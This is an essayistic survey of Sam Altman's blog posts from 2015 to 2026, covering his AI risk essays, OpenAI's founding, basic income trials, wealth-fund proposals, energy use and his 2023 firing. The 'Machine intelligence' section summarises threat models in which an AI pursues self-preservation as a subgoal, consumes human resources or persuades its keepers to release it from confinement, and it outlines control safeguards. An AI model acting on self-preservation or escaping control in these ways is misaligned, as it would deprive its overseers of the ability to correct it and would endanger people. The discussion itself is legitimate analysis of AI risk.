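# Sam Altman's blog, from "Machine intelligence" (2015) to "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) and after

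## The blog and its early warnings about machine intelligence, 2015 to 2017

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He co-founded it in December 2015, while he was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds early-stage start-ups and had backed Dropbox, Reddit and Airbnb. He led Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. He has kept a personal blog throughout. Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) reported that he used it in April 2026 to write about an attack on his home.

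The blog mixes advice to founders, productivity tips, essays on politics and technology, and company news. In early 2015, a list of start-up maxims appeared directly below an essay on human extinction. In the same weeks, Altman published *Technology predictions*, a list of famous wrong forecasts, some of which he admitted were probably apocryphal. The last entry was "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", which he credited to "many otherwise smart people, 2015". Two of his best-known essays, "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) and "The Intelligence Age" (2024), are outside the blog, on separate pages of his site.

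Altman uses several terms loosely. Superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) is his 2015 name for machines that surpass human intelligence. He later preferred artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and took it to mean a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means getting AI systems to learn and act on what people really want over the long term. The singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict.

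By 2025 Altman's blog had become harder to distinguish from OpenAI's own. In *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote that *Three Observations* "sort of reads like an official OpenAI blog post". In September 2025 Altman published *Jakub and Szymon*, a tribute to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor. He credits them with leading the main training run of GPT-4 and helping to start the company's work on reasoning models. Three weeks later he used the blog to launch a product.

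The product was Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. In his launch post, Altman made the unusual promise that OpenAI would discontinue the service if most users, looking back over six months, did not feel that it had made their lives better and OpenAI could not fix that. At launch, copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their characters in the app. Users quickly filled Sora with clips of South Park, Dragon Ball Z and SpongeBob SquarePants, Cartoon Brew reported, and talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. On 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman (2025), in *Sora update #1*, promised owners "more granular control over generation of characters" and a share of the revenue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) describes this as a switch to opt-in. Altman's wording was a little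 softer. He said the new control would be "similar to" the opt-in rule that already covered people's likenesses, and that some unwanted clips might still get through. The film studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association, was not satisfied. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), its chairman, Charles Rivkin, insisted that preventing infringement remained OpenAI's job.

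OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March 2026, a week short of six months after the launch, and closed the app and website on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and the company's wish to narrow its focus, and adds that downloads had dropped 45% by January. The promise about users' lives does not seem to have been a factor. A deal in which Disney was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI collapsed before either company paid anything. AP (2026) also noted that there had been complaints about deepfakes since the app's release.

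### "Machine intelligence", parts 1 and 2

Altman had no AI company of his own when he published the first of two posts on machine intelligence. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* dates it to 25 February 2015. He told readers to expect the second post the next day, but it took longer. VentureBeat covered part 2 the day it appeared and said part 1 had come out the previous week, so part 2 dates from the first week of March.

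Altman opens *Machine intelligence, part 1* with the claim that SMI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, but he doubted that any of them would kill everyone.

Altman argues that a machine could destroy people without hating them, because most goals, followed far enough, could use resources that humans now use. He compares this to washing our hands, which kills bacteria that are in the way, though we bear them no ill will. Developers usually give a program a "fitness function", a measure that it tries to maximise. Altman thinks somebody will probably try "survive and reproduce" as that measure sooner or later. Even if nobody does, survival is a useful subgoal for many other aims, because a machine that no longer exists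 cannot achieve them. Developers also cannot count on seeing trouble in advance. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, Altman had learned that programs often reach their objective in ways nobody predicted.

Altman calls Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) the best thing he has seen on the topic but doesn't say which ideas he took from it. The book does contain most of his argument in outline. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that systems with very different final goals would still tend to seek the same means, including self-preservation and resources. Those claims cover Altman's points about a machine indifferent to humans and about survival as a subgoal. Bostrom also uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine fulfilling the letter of its goal in a way its makers never intended, which is the point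 Altman makes with an example from his student days. The evolutionary framing is more Altman's own. He writes that if humans stop being the fittest species and disappear, that is in some sense "the system working as designed", but that as a human he feels we should fight it.

Bostrom and Altman differ on speed. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. Altman warns that progress may look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", but he adds in brackets that it may also be so gradual that "we may barely perceive it happening". The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued at length in 2008 over whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly. Altman does not take a side. His bracketed remark matters for what he wrote later because it shows that he considered a gradual singularity possible from the beginning.

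Altman's mathematics here is loose. He calls progress "a double exponential function" because, he says, human-written programs and computing power improve exponentially and self-improving software will too. But multiplying two exponentials gives only a steeper single exponential: exp(at) × exp(bt) = exp((a+b)t). A double exponential, of the form exp(exp(t)), has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI and so speeds up the next round, might conceivably produce such growth, but Altman does not try to show that each round would raise the rate by enough.

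Altman is more careful about dates. He finds it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether SMI is ten or a hundred years off, mainly because he thinks our intuitions about it are unreliable. People stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it, as happened with chess. Human thought may also emerge from a few algorithms and a lot of computing power, in which case researchers could be one algorithm away or completely off track. He calls it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to grant that SMI would be very dangerous and then dismiss it as remote. This argument works as a reason to take the problem seriously, but it is weaker support for the opening claim. The danger he describes arises only if a machine's makers choose its goal badly or lose control of it, and Altman gives little reason in part 1 to expect that they will.

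Part 2 turns to remedies, which Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, looks for in the law. He thought that governments often over-regulate technology, and made an exception where the survival of humanity was in question. The United States would need a new agency for the work, because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community". The rules should deal with people who misuse machine intelligence, say to wreck financial markets or air traffic control, and also with accidents, in which somebody builds an SMI and it behaves unpredictably. He made five proposals:

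1. Regulators watch progress. They look for groups anywhere in the world that are training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one, and companies periodically show them what their systems can do, without having to reveal how.
2. Developers work under safeguards. Beyond some checkpoint they might have to use only computers cut off from every network, have a human approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
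3. The first SMI operates under fixed rules: it causes no direct or indirect harm to humanity, it detects other SMIs under development but does nothing about them, and otherwise it has no effect on the world.
4. Governments fund research and development generously at groups that comply, above all research on safety.
5. Somebody works out a longer-term framework for living with SMI. The most optimistic version Altman could see was "the human/machine merge".

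Altman expected the safeguards to catch accidental errors and little else, since "humans will always be the weak link", an allusion to thought experiments in which a confined AI persuades its keeper to let it out. He also wrote that nobody knew how to implement the rules for the first SMI. A further problem, which he does not raise, is that a machine allowed to detect rivals but not to affect the world in any other way could not protect anyone from those rivals or cure a disease. The third proposal would give up nearly everything that would make SMI worth building, and it would provide safety only until someone else built a second one.

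The proposal to monitor progress looks stronger, because it doesn't depend on unsolved science. Altman's account of enforcement was also plausible. He thought the first SMI was more likely to come from a large, well-funded group than from a lone inventor in a garage, and that the investors behind such groups would not want to break major laws. He answered the worry that regulation would give the lead to another country by arguing that American companies were too far ahead for "a little bit of regulation" to matter.

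Near the end, Altman writes that SMI could solve many of humanity's serious problems, "but in my opinion it is not the default case". This goes further than anything in part 1, because it implies that people have to bring about a good future against the odds. He closes by thanking seven people for reading drafts of both posts and singles out Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"), who later worked at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic.

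### From the warning to OpenAI

Altman was joining an existing conversation. Bostrom's book had come out the year before, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had helped bring the subject into the mainstream, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records. Musk had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014. VentureBeat treated part 2 as another statement in this line, mentioning Musk and Bill Gates. It went through the proposals respectfully but misdescribed the first, a search for groups that train or use machine intelligence, as a way to measure the technology's "benefit".

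People who already worked on the risk were delighted. At a conference that June, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though great companies would emerge in the meantime. He added that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Galef (2015) discussed the remark in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. She calculated that the sum was roughly 10,000 times the size of the institute's own grant programme, and joked that it might be time for Altman-for-president advertisements.

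By then Altman was also working on an answer that did not depend on any government. In May and June 2015 he and Musk emailed about a "Manhattan Project" for AI under Y Combinator, with a non-profit foundation that would own the technology. That summer he arranged a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss a research organisation. The guests included Musk, Amodei, the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who had just left the payments company Stripe. Timelines Wiki dates the dinner to around July, but Brockman remembers it being in August, when OpenAI was "just an idea".

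The first public step came on 7 October, when *YC Research* (Altman, 2015) announced a laboratory for work that does not suit a start-up, such as very long-term research. Altman gave $10 million of his own money and expected to name the first research group within a couple of months, according to The Next Web's *Y Combinator is launching a research lab for moonshot projects* (2015). VentureBeat's *Sam Altman commits $10M to start Y Combinator research lab* reported that the lab would be a non-profit and make its intellectual property free to everyone. In November, Altman and Musk were still planning the AI project as "YC AI", with bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that could endanger humanity. Musk wanted the project to be independent of Y Combinator and pressed for a funding commitment of $1 billion.

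OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from donors, including YC Research. It wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to spread as widely and evenly as possible. Researchers would publish their work, and the company would share any patents with the world.

This fits poorly with the posts of that spring. The announcement acknowledges that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly, but it doesn't mention regulators, checkpoints or outside review, the main proposals of part 2. Its remedy, wide distribution, mainly addresses the danger that a few people will control the technology. Six days later, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) criticised that gap with a parable about a cheap atomic bomb that tends to explode during construction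 unless its builder gets everything right. To make sure that no country can monopolise it, the elites post instructions to every household, and within a week the world is destroyed. If accidents are the main danger, as much of "Machine intelligence" implies, openness increases the risk by letting more people build the technology. In March 2016 Brockman qualified OpenAI's commitment to openness in an answer he prepared for *Wired*, which said that the company was sharing all its research for now but might in the long run withhold technologies that looked dangerous.

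### "The Merge" (2017)

In part 2, Altman put off the question of how to live alongside SMI, writing "We don't have to figure this out today". He returned to it on 7 December 2017 in *The Merge*, which starts from a Silicon Valley pastime, guessing the year in which humans and machines will merge. Most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. By the merge he means humans and machines growing together, whether through electrodes in the brain or because we all become "really close friends with a chatbot".

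Altman thinks a merge is probably the best case because he expects conflict without one. If two species want the same thing and only one can have it, he argues, they will fight, and in this case both want to be "the dominant species on the planet and beyond". A merge would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other's well-being. This danger of a rival that wants what we want differs from the one in part 1, where the machine wiped people out while pursuing another goal. Altman does not explain why an AI would want dominance. He could have used the survival subgoal from his earlier post, but a machine that seeks resources only as a means has no obvious reason to care about its teammates, and merging would help only if human concerns still influenced the combined being.

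Altman suggests that the word "singularity" had fallen out of use partly because it implies a single moment, and the merge now looked gradual to him. He believed it had started a few years before. In his account, phones tell us what to do and when, social media feeds determine how we feel, and no single person any longer understands the algorithms behind them. People improve the software, the software changes people, and computers help to design better chips. He says he had become extremely addicted to the internet himself. This is thin evidence for so large a claim, since habitually checking a phone shows dependence but hardly shows that two species are becoming one. His view of the merge as gradual does, however, explain why he expected no clear threshold and wrote that "gradual processes are hard to notice".

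Altman did not think a gradual merge would be slow or safe. He expected it sooner than most people did and again appealed to "double exponential functions", this time because hardware and the number of capable people in AI were both growing exponentially. The product of those two trends is again a single exponential. He thought the process probably could not be stopped, and he ended by calling for worldwide coordination, in less detail than in 2015.

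In *The Merge*, Altman describes two futures. In one, humans serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, the small program that starts up a larger one, and then fade away. In the other, they merge with it successfully. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in a 2026 Truthdig article, *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, that both futures end the human species. Torres reasons that a superintelligence cannot become a biological human, so the two can form one team only if humans become digital, and a digital mind is no longer *Homo sapiens*. Torres cites a 2016 interview in *The New Yorker*, in which Altman said that in the "full-on-crazy version of the merge" people upload their brains into the cloud, and that he would love that. Torres also doubts that the owners of such technology would offer it to most people.

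Part of Torres's argument overreaches. Altman presented uploading as one version of the merge. His remark in the same interview that "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us" was about a world with no merge at all, but Torres applies it to individuals who decline to take part. *The Merge* also offers the start of a reply, because the mild forms of merging it describes, the phone and the friendly chatbot, leave human biology alone. Torres answers that making friends with an AI is not a true merge, and that objection is hard to escape on Altman's own premises. Friendship with a chatbot does not stop two species from competing for one position, and the forms of merging that might are the ones that change human beings most.

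Altman writes that we will be the first species "to design our own descendants", and he never claims that humanity would remain unchanged. He appears to consider those descendants a continuation of us, a view Torres rejects, but he gives no argument for it in 2017. When he returned to the merge in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he added that some people would probably "plug in" and that many others would choose to go on living much as they do now.

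## Jobs, income, energy and computing power: how the posts would share the gains

About a year before he wrote about human extinction, Altman argued in *Technology and wealth inequality* (2014) that technology multiplies differences in ability and effort, so it creates more wealth but concentrates it among fewer people. He expected computers to take over nearly all manufacturing and most "rote work". He admitted that he had no great answers, but favoured better education, above all in technology. If that failed and billions of people had no work, he thought governments would have to give them money. He considered a basic income of $15,000 a year for every American adult, which he estimated would cost about $3.5 trillion, a little over 20% of GDP at the time, before any savings on existing benefits.

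A year later, in *The Software Revolution* (2015), Altman was gloomier. He wrote that the industrial revolution created lots of jobs because its machines needed huge numbers of people to run them, but he considered that an anomaly which had taught people to expect too much. He expected software to do what technology usually does, "create wealth but destroy jobs". He was sure that governments would redistribute money but doubted that this would give anyone "something fulfilling to do". In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he still expected "whole classes of jobs going away", but he offered the industrial revolution as a good example of how people find new things to do, without explaining why his view of it had changed.

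By then, Altman's hopes for education also looked doubtful, because they assumed that humans would stay ahead in creative thinking while machines did the routine work. In April 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2, he observed that AI seemed to be arriving in the opposite order, with creative work first and physical labour last.

### The cash trial

In January 2016 Altman used Y Combinator's blog to advertise for somebody to study basic income full-time for five years. In *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) was fairly confident that the United States would eventually adopt some version of it, but he first wanted data on whether people would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received. Four months later, in *Moving Forward on Basic Income*, Altman (2016) announced a pilot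 in Oakland, California, and named Elizabeth Rhodes, who had just finished a doctorate in social work and political science, as research director. More than 1,000 people had applied.

The main trial ran for three years in cities, suburbs and rural counties around Dallas and Chicago. Y Combinator's research arm, by then called OpenResearch, enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40, whose household incomes averaged about $29,900. It randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month with no conditions. The other 2,000, the control group, got $50 a month. According to the University of Toronto Department of Economics' *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments.

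Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked somewhat less. Their estimates have moved since the first version, whose abstract OpenResearch posted as *NBER Working Paper*:

| Effect of $1,000 a month, compared with the control group | First version | Revision of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income, leaving out the payments | about $1,500 a year lower | about $1,800 a year lower |
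| Share of people in the labour market | 2.0 percentage points lower | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Hours worked per week | 1.3 to 1.4 fewer | 1 to 2 fewer |

Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. A household's other income fell by about 28 cents for each dollar it received. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients' average individual income in the third year, including the payments, was still roughly $10,000 higher than the control group's.

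These results answer most of Altman's questions, though not in the way he seems to have hoped. The largest share of the freed time went to leisure. Recipients said they were more interested in starting a business, but the payments had almost no measured effect on whether they started one. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality and no significant effect on degrees, although the estimates for younger recipients were larger. Well-being rose in the first year and then fell back to the control group's level. OpenResearch's summary is warmer and focuses on individuals. One father halved his 50-hour week to be with his four-year-old son, and another recipient took a lower-paid job that led to a salary of almost six figures. Both accounts can be true, because people may value time with a child more than the wages they give up for it, and average hours worked don't measure that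 gain.

Employment results look better in other American trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calculated a mean effect of +0.8 percentage points on employment across 30 randomised pilots. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes that cash strengthens employment, but the group campaigns for such programmes, and its evidence mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and recipients' own reports. The size of the payments probably explains some of the disagreement. Vivalt and colleagues point out that several well-known pilots paid $333 to $450 a month, or made a single payment, and a smaller sum gives people less reason to change how much they work.

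OpenResearch has also followed participants since the payments stopped. *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, by Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, describes a plan to analyse outcomes up to March 2026. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register their experiments, added that plan in July. The results should show whether a few years of extra money have any lasting effect.

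Altman proposed basic income for a future in which machines have taken the jobs. The trial began during the pandemic, and employment among recipients rose from 58% to 72% while it ran. It therefore measured how many people will leave work when jobs are available and they receive $1,000 a month. Even with further follow-up, it cannot show how people would live without jobs, or how prices and taxes would change if everybody received the money.

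### The American Equity Fund

By 2021 Altman's focus had shifted from income to ownership. In "Moore's Law for Everything", he predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and shift power from workers to owners of capital (Altman, 2021). The title refers to the rule of thumb that chips double in power for the same price about every two years. He imagined housing, education and food halving in cost at that pace. Taxes on wages would raise less and less in such an economy, so he proposed taxing companies and land, which would still be valuable.

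His American Equity Fund would take 2.5% of the market value of every company above a certain size each year, paid in shares, and 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, paid in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would then get a yearly distribution of cash and shares. Altman estimated that this would come to about $13,500 per adult after a decade. He assumed that US companies were worth $50 trillion and private land $30 trillion, that both would double in ten years, that the tax itself would knock 15% off their value, and that 250 million adults would share the proceeds. The sum works:

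| | Value in 2021 | Doubled | After the 15% drop | 2.5% levy | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $50 trillion | $100 trillion | $85 trillion | $2.125 trillion | $8,500 |
| Land | $30 trillion | $60 trillion | $51 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $5,100 |
| Total | $80 trillion | $160 trillion | $136 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $13,600 |

The total is close to the $3.5 trillion of his 2014 basic income, but several assumptions are generous. Half of the payment comes from the doubling. The calculation also includes every company, although small ones would be exempt from the tax. And Altman wanted to phase the tax in, reaching the full 2.5% only when GDP had grown by 50%, which he says took 13 years last time. To reach that point within the decade, the economy would have to grow by about 4.1% a year. So the $13,500 already depends on faster growth, though he presents it as what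 people would get even without a boost from AI.

The 15% drop looks too small as well. A standard formula values a share at its yearly payout divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which payouts grow: P = D/(r − g). A permanent 2.5% tax widens that gap, giving P = D/(r − g + 0.025). If the payout was 4% of the price before the tax, the price falls by 2.5/6.5, or 38%. If companies and land both lost that much value, the payment would be about $9,800. The formula is crude, and $9,800 is still a lot of money, but the tax base would be much smaller than Altman supposed.

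The main economic objection is that a tax on a company's value penalises it for keeping money in the business. Profits that it reinvests successfully raise its valuation and therefore next year's tax bill, whereas money paid out to shareholders escapes the tax. Altman concedes that this is a larger problem than companies moving abroad, which he would address with a test based on how much of a company's revenue comes from America. His only answer to the investment problem is a general rule that the tax must be much smaller than companies' average growth. A 2.5% tax is about a third of the 7.2% annual growth needed to double in a decade. The land tax is easier to defend because it can't reduce the supply of land. Many economists like the idea for this reason, and Altman credits it to the nineteenth-century writer Henry George.

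Altman thought the fund would make the politicians who adopted it enormously popular. In an introduction to his *New York Times* interview, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman on the A.I. Revolution, Trillionaires and the Future*, the writer was less sure, arguing that if AI creates wealth largely by destroying jobs, politics decides whether the outcome is utopia or feudalism. A fund on this scale would need Congress to tax the country's richest owners just as their wealth, and presumably their influence, was growing fastest.

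### From ownership to access

Over the next few years, Altman's posts put more weight on giving people AI itself. In "GPT-4o" (13 May 2024), he wrote that OpenAI had originally expected to build AI and use it to create benefits for the world, but that it now looked as though "other people will use it to create all sorts of amazing things". He saw OpenAI's part as supplying the tool free or at a low price, and he was proud that the best model in the world was free in ChatGPT, "without ads or anything like that". OpenAI began testing ads in the free version in early 2026.

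Giving people access to AI does not address the question Altman raised in 2014. A free chatbot can teach a student or help someone start a business, but it can replace a lost salary only if its user can sell what it helps to make, which is harder when everyone else has the same chatbot. Altman seems to have seen this problem. In *Three Observations* he worried that "the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up", and said OpenAI was open to strange-sounding ideas such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI (compute is the computing power that trains and runs the models). On a podcast in May 2024, he had suggested more specifically that people might use their share, resell it or donate it to something like cancer research.

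The right to resell a share matters a great deal, because it lets people earn income that rises with demand for AI, even if AI has taken their job. A share they can only use gives them access to AI but no income. *Three Observations* doesn't settle whether people could resell their share, and Altman adds there that relentlessly cutting the price of AI might work as well. Lower prices would help people as consumers but do little for somebody whose employer can now buy the same work for almost nothing.

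In April 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject of ownership in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals for the approach to superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that they included a public wealth fund, safety-net programmes that respond quickly and faster work on the electricity grid. The fund would pay all citizens directly, according to *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence*, and the paper also suggested a "robot tax" on companies that save heavily by replacing workers. Salvaggio (2026) scorned the paper in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, noting that it came out as the company faced growing competition and prepared to sell shares to the public. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026)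 announced grants to 14 outside projects to test and build on the ideas.

The contribution under discussion is much smaller than the levy Altman proposed in 2021. OpenAI has reportedly offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its equity, after more than a year of talks with the White House, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Altman was floating 5% from each of the leading AI companies. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at $850 billion and notes that no legal mechanism for such a scheme existed. At that value, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or a one-time $170 for each of the 250 million adults in Altman's proposal. The American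 Equity Fund would have taken as much from OpenAI in about two years and kept collecting after that, and it would have applied to every other large company as well.

A donated stake could still become valuable if the AI companies come to dominate the economy. It would also give the government a financial interest in the valuations of companies it may need to restrain. Altman saw a version of this problem in 2021, when he wrote that leaders would have to balance the public's wish for rising share prices against goals such as protecting the environment.

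### Fusion and a gigawatt a week

Cheap AI for everyone requires a great deal of electricity, and since 2014 Altman had been investing in Helion, an American company that hopes to generate power from nuclear fusion, the process that heats the sun. In November 2021, he announced on his blog that he was putting in more money and that Helion had "a clear path to net electricity by 2024", meaning that its machine would produce more electricity than it used. In a July 2022 recruiting post, he said that progress had been even faster than he expected. He wrote that Helion was on pace to show a net gain from fusion in 2024 and to resolve every question that stood in the way of designing a generator for mass production. The long-term goals were a price of one cent per kilowatt-hour and enough factory capacity to match the world's current electricity demand within ten years.

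Helion missed the date. Fusion projects often run late, and Altman, as an investor in the company, was not the best source for a cautious schedule. In February 2026 Helion announced that Polaris, its seventh prototype, had heated its fuel to 150 million degrees Celsius and fused deuterium with tritium, two forms of hydrogen. That is progress in physics, but Helion did not report producing net electricity. It has a contract to supply Microsoft with power from its first plant, in Washington state, starting in 2028.

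Altman's plans for using electricity still grew. In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), he wrote that 10 gigawatts of compute might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer, or to tutor every student on Earth, and that nobody would want to choose between them. He gave no calculation for these estimates. He proposed a factory that could produce "a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week", which he expected to take years to achieve.

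A gigawatt a week is 52 gigawatts a year, which would use about 455 terawatt-hours annually if it ran around the clock. The United States used roughly 4,100 terawatt-hours in 2024, so each year of production would add about 11% to that consumption, and nine years would double it. Altman hoped to build much, but not all, of this capacity in America. OpenAI's actual growth has been far smaller. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to about 1.9 in 2025, an increase that Altman's factory would produce in nine days.

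### How much a ChatGPT query uses

People worried about AI's energy use had often asked Altman how much a single ChatGPT query takes. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that the average query uses 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second, and 0.000085 gallons of water, a fifteenth of a teaspoon. The household comparisons are right, but Altman did not say how he calculated the figures, which models the average covered, what counted as a query, or whether he had included cooling, idle servers or training.

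The figure is plausible for a short text exchange. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical GPT-4o query in February 2025. That August, Google reported 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres of water for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. Google did publish its method, which counted idle machines and cooling but not training. Altman's water figure converts to 0.32 millilitres, so both companies' figures work out to about one litre of water per kilowatt-hour. Google's water figure covers only cooling at its data centres and omits the water that power stations consume. The similar ratio suggests that Altman's does too.

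Heavy use affects Google's median and Altman's average differently. A few enormous tasks can raise an average while leaving a median unchanged, and even the average doesn't show how large those tasks are. For example, ninety-nine queries at 0.2 watt-hours and one at 14.2 average 0.34. Real queries vary at least that much. Epoch AI estimated that a query with a very long document attached could take almost 40 watt-hours. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and an agent may call a model hundreds of times to carry out one instruction. Such uses have grown a great deal since Altman published his number in June 2025.

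Even if the number is accurate, it is a poor guide to OpenAI's total consumption. In July 2025 the company told Axios that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, those prompts would use 850 megawatt-hours a day. That is a constant draw of about 35 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. They would also use about 210,000 gallons of water a day. But 35 megawatts is less than 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts that Friar reported for 2025. Even allowing for growth during the year and for machines running below capacity, most of OpenAI's computing power must go to other uses, such as training, research, video and the services it sells to businesses.

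The same arithmetic complicates Altman's prediction that the cost of intelligence will converge towards the cost of electricity. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a fairly typical industrial price, the power for all 2.5 billion prompts would cost about $85,000 a day. Helion's one-cent electricity would save OpenAI less than $80,000 a day. For ordinary questions, most of the cost is in the chips and the buildings that house them, and cheap fusion would do little to make those affordable for everyone.

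## The forecasts of 2024 and 2025 and how they have fared

Altman's proposals for sharing the gains from AI are urgent only if very powerful AI is near. In 2015 he would not say whether it was ten years away or a hundred. He was more specific in four essays published between September 2024 and June 2025, in which he treats superintelligence as a project already under way.

### "A few thousand days"

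"The Intelligence Age" appeared on 23 September 2024. In it, Altman explains recent progress by saying that "deep learning worked", that it improved predictably with scale, and that people kept putting more resources into it. Deep learning means training large neural networks on data instead of writing rules by hand. Altman writes that it can learn any distribution of data, or the underlying rules that produce the data, and he expects more computing power and data to keep making it better at hard problems. He predicted personal assistants, customised teaching and help with health care in the near term, and later AI systems that make scientific discoveries on their own, as The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* reported.

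Most of the coverage, including *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024), focused on one sentence, in which Altman thought it possible that we would have superintelligence "in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer. Counted from the day he published the essay, 1,000 days end in June 2027, 2,000 in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032. Futurism allowed for anything from 2,000 to 8,000 days, or as late as 2046. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler thought any number below 10,000 was reasonable, which extends the range to 2052, and that "it may take longer" meant there was no firm date. The early 2030s are probably the most natural reading.

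The argument supports the claim that AI is heading toward superintelligence better than it supports the date. A date would require estimates of how much scale superintelligence needs and how fast the industry can supply it, and Altman gives neither. There is less reason now than in 2024 to doubt that a system that learns from human writing could get far beyond the people who wrote it. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, where human performance sets no ceiling, and in 2026 such models proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Siegler suspected that the real purpose of the essay was to ask governments for chips and energy just before a United Nations meeting. Altman does warn in it that, without enough infrastructure, people will fight wars over AI and mostly the rich will use it.

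### The firing, and the claim about AGI

In "Reflections" (January 2025), Altman looks back on the two years since the launch of ChatGPT and describes how OpenAI repeatedly found that it had to change. Its founders had expected to do research and had not foreseen that they would need a product company or "such a crazy amount of capital". ChatGPT began as a demonstration with the working name "Chat With GPT-3.5", and Altman was surprised that it started the AI boom.

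The most personal passage is about Friday, 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman on a video call and announced it on the company's blog right afterwards. He was in a hotel room in Las Vegas, and it felt like "a dream gone wrong". He writes that nobody could get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why. He calls the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He wishes he had done things differently but doesn't say how.

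The board did give a brief reason, saying that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, which made it hard for them to do their job. He leaves this out. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire him, gave a fuller account on a podcast that May. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Sutskever, who had also voted to fire him, later testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about a 52-page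 memo he had written for the directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

Altman is right that the board handled the firing badly, since it could not explain its decision even to OpenAI's own employees. But "Reflections" does not help readers judge whether the board's complaint was justified.

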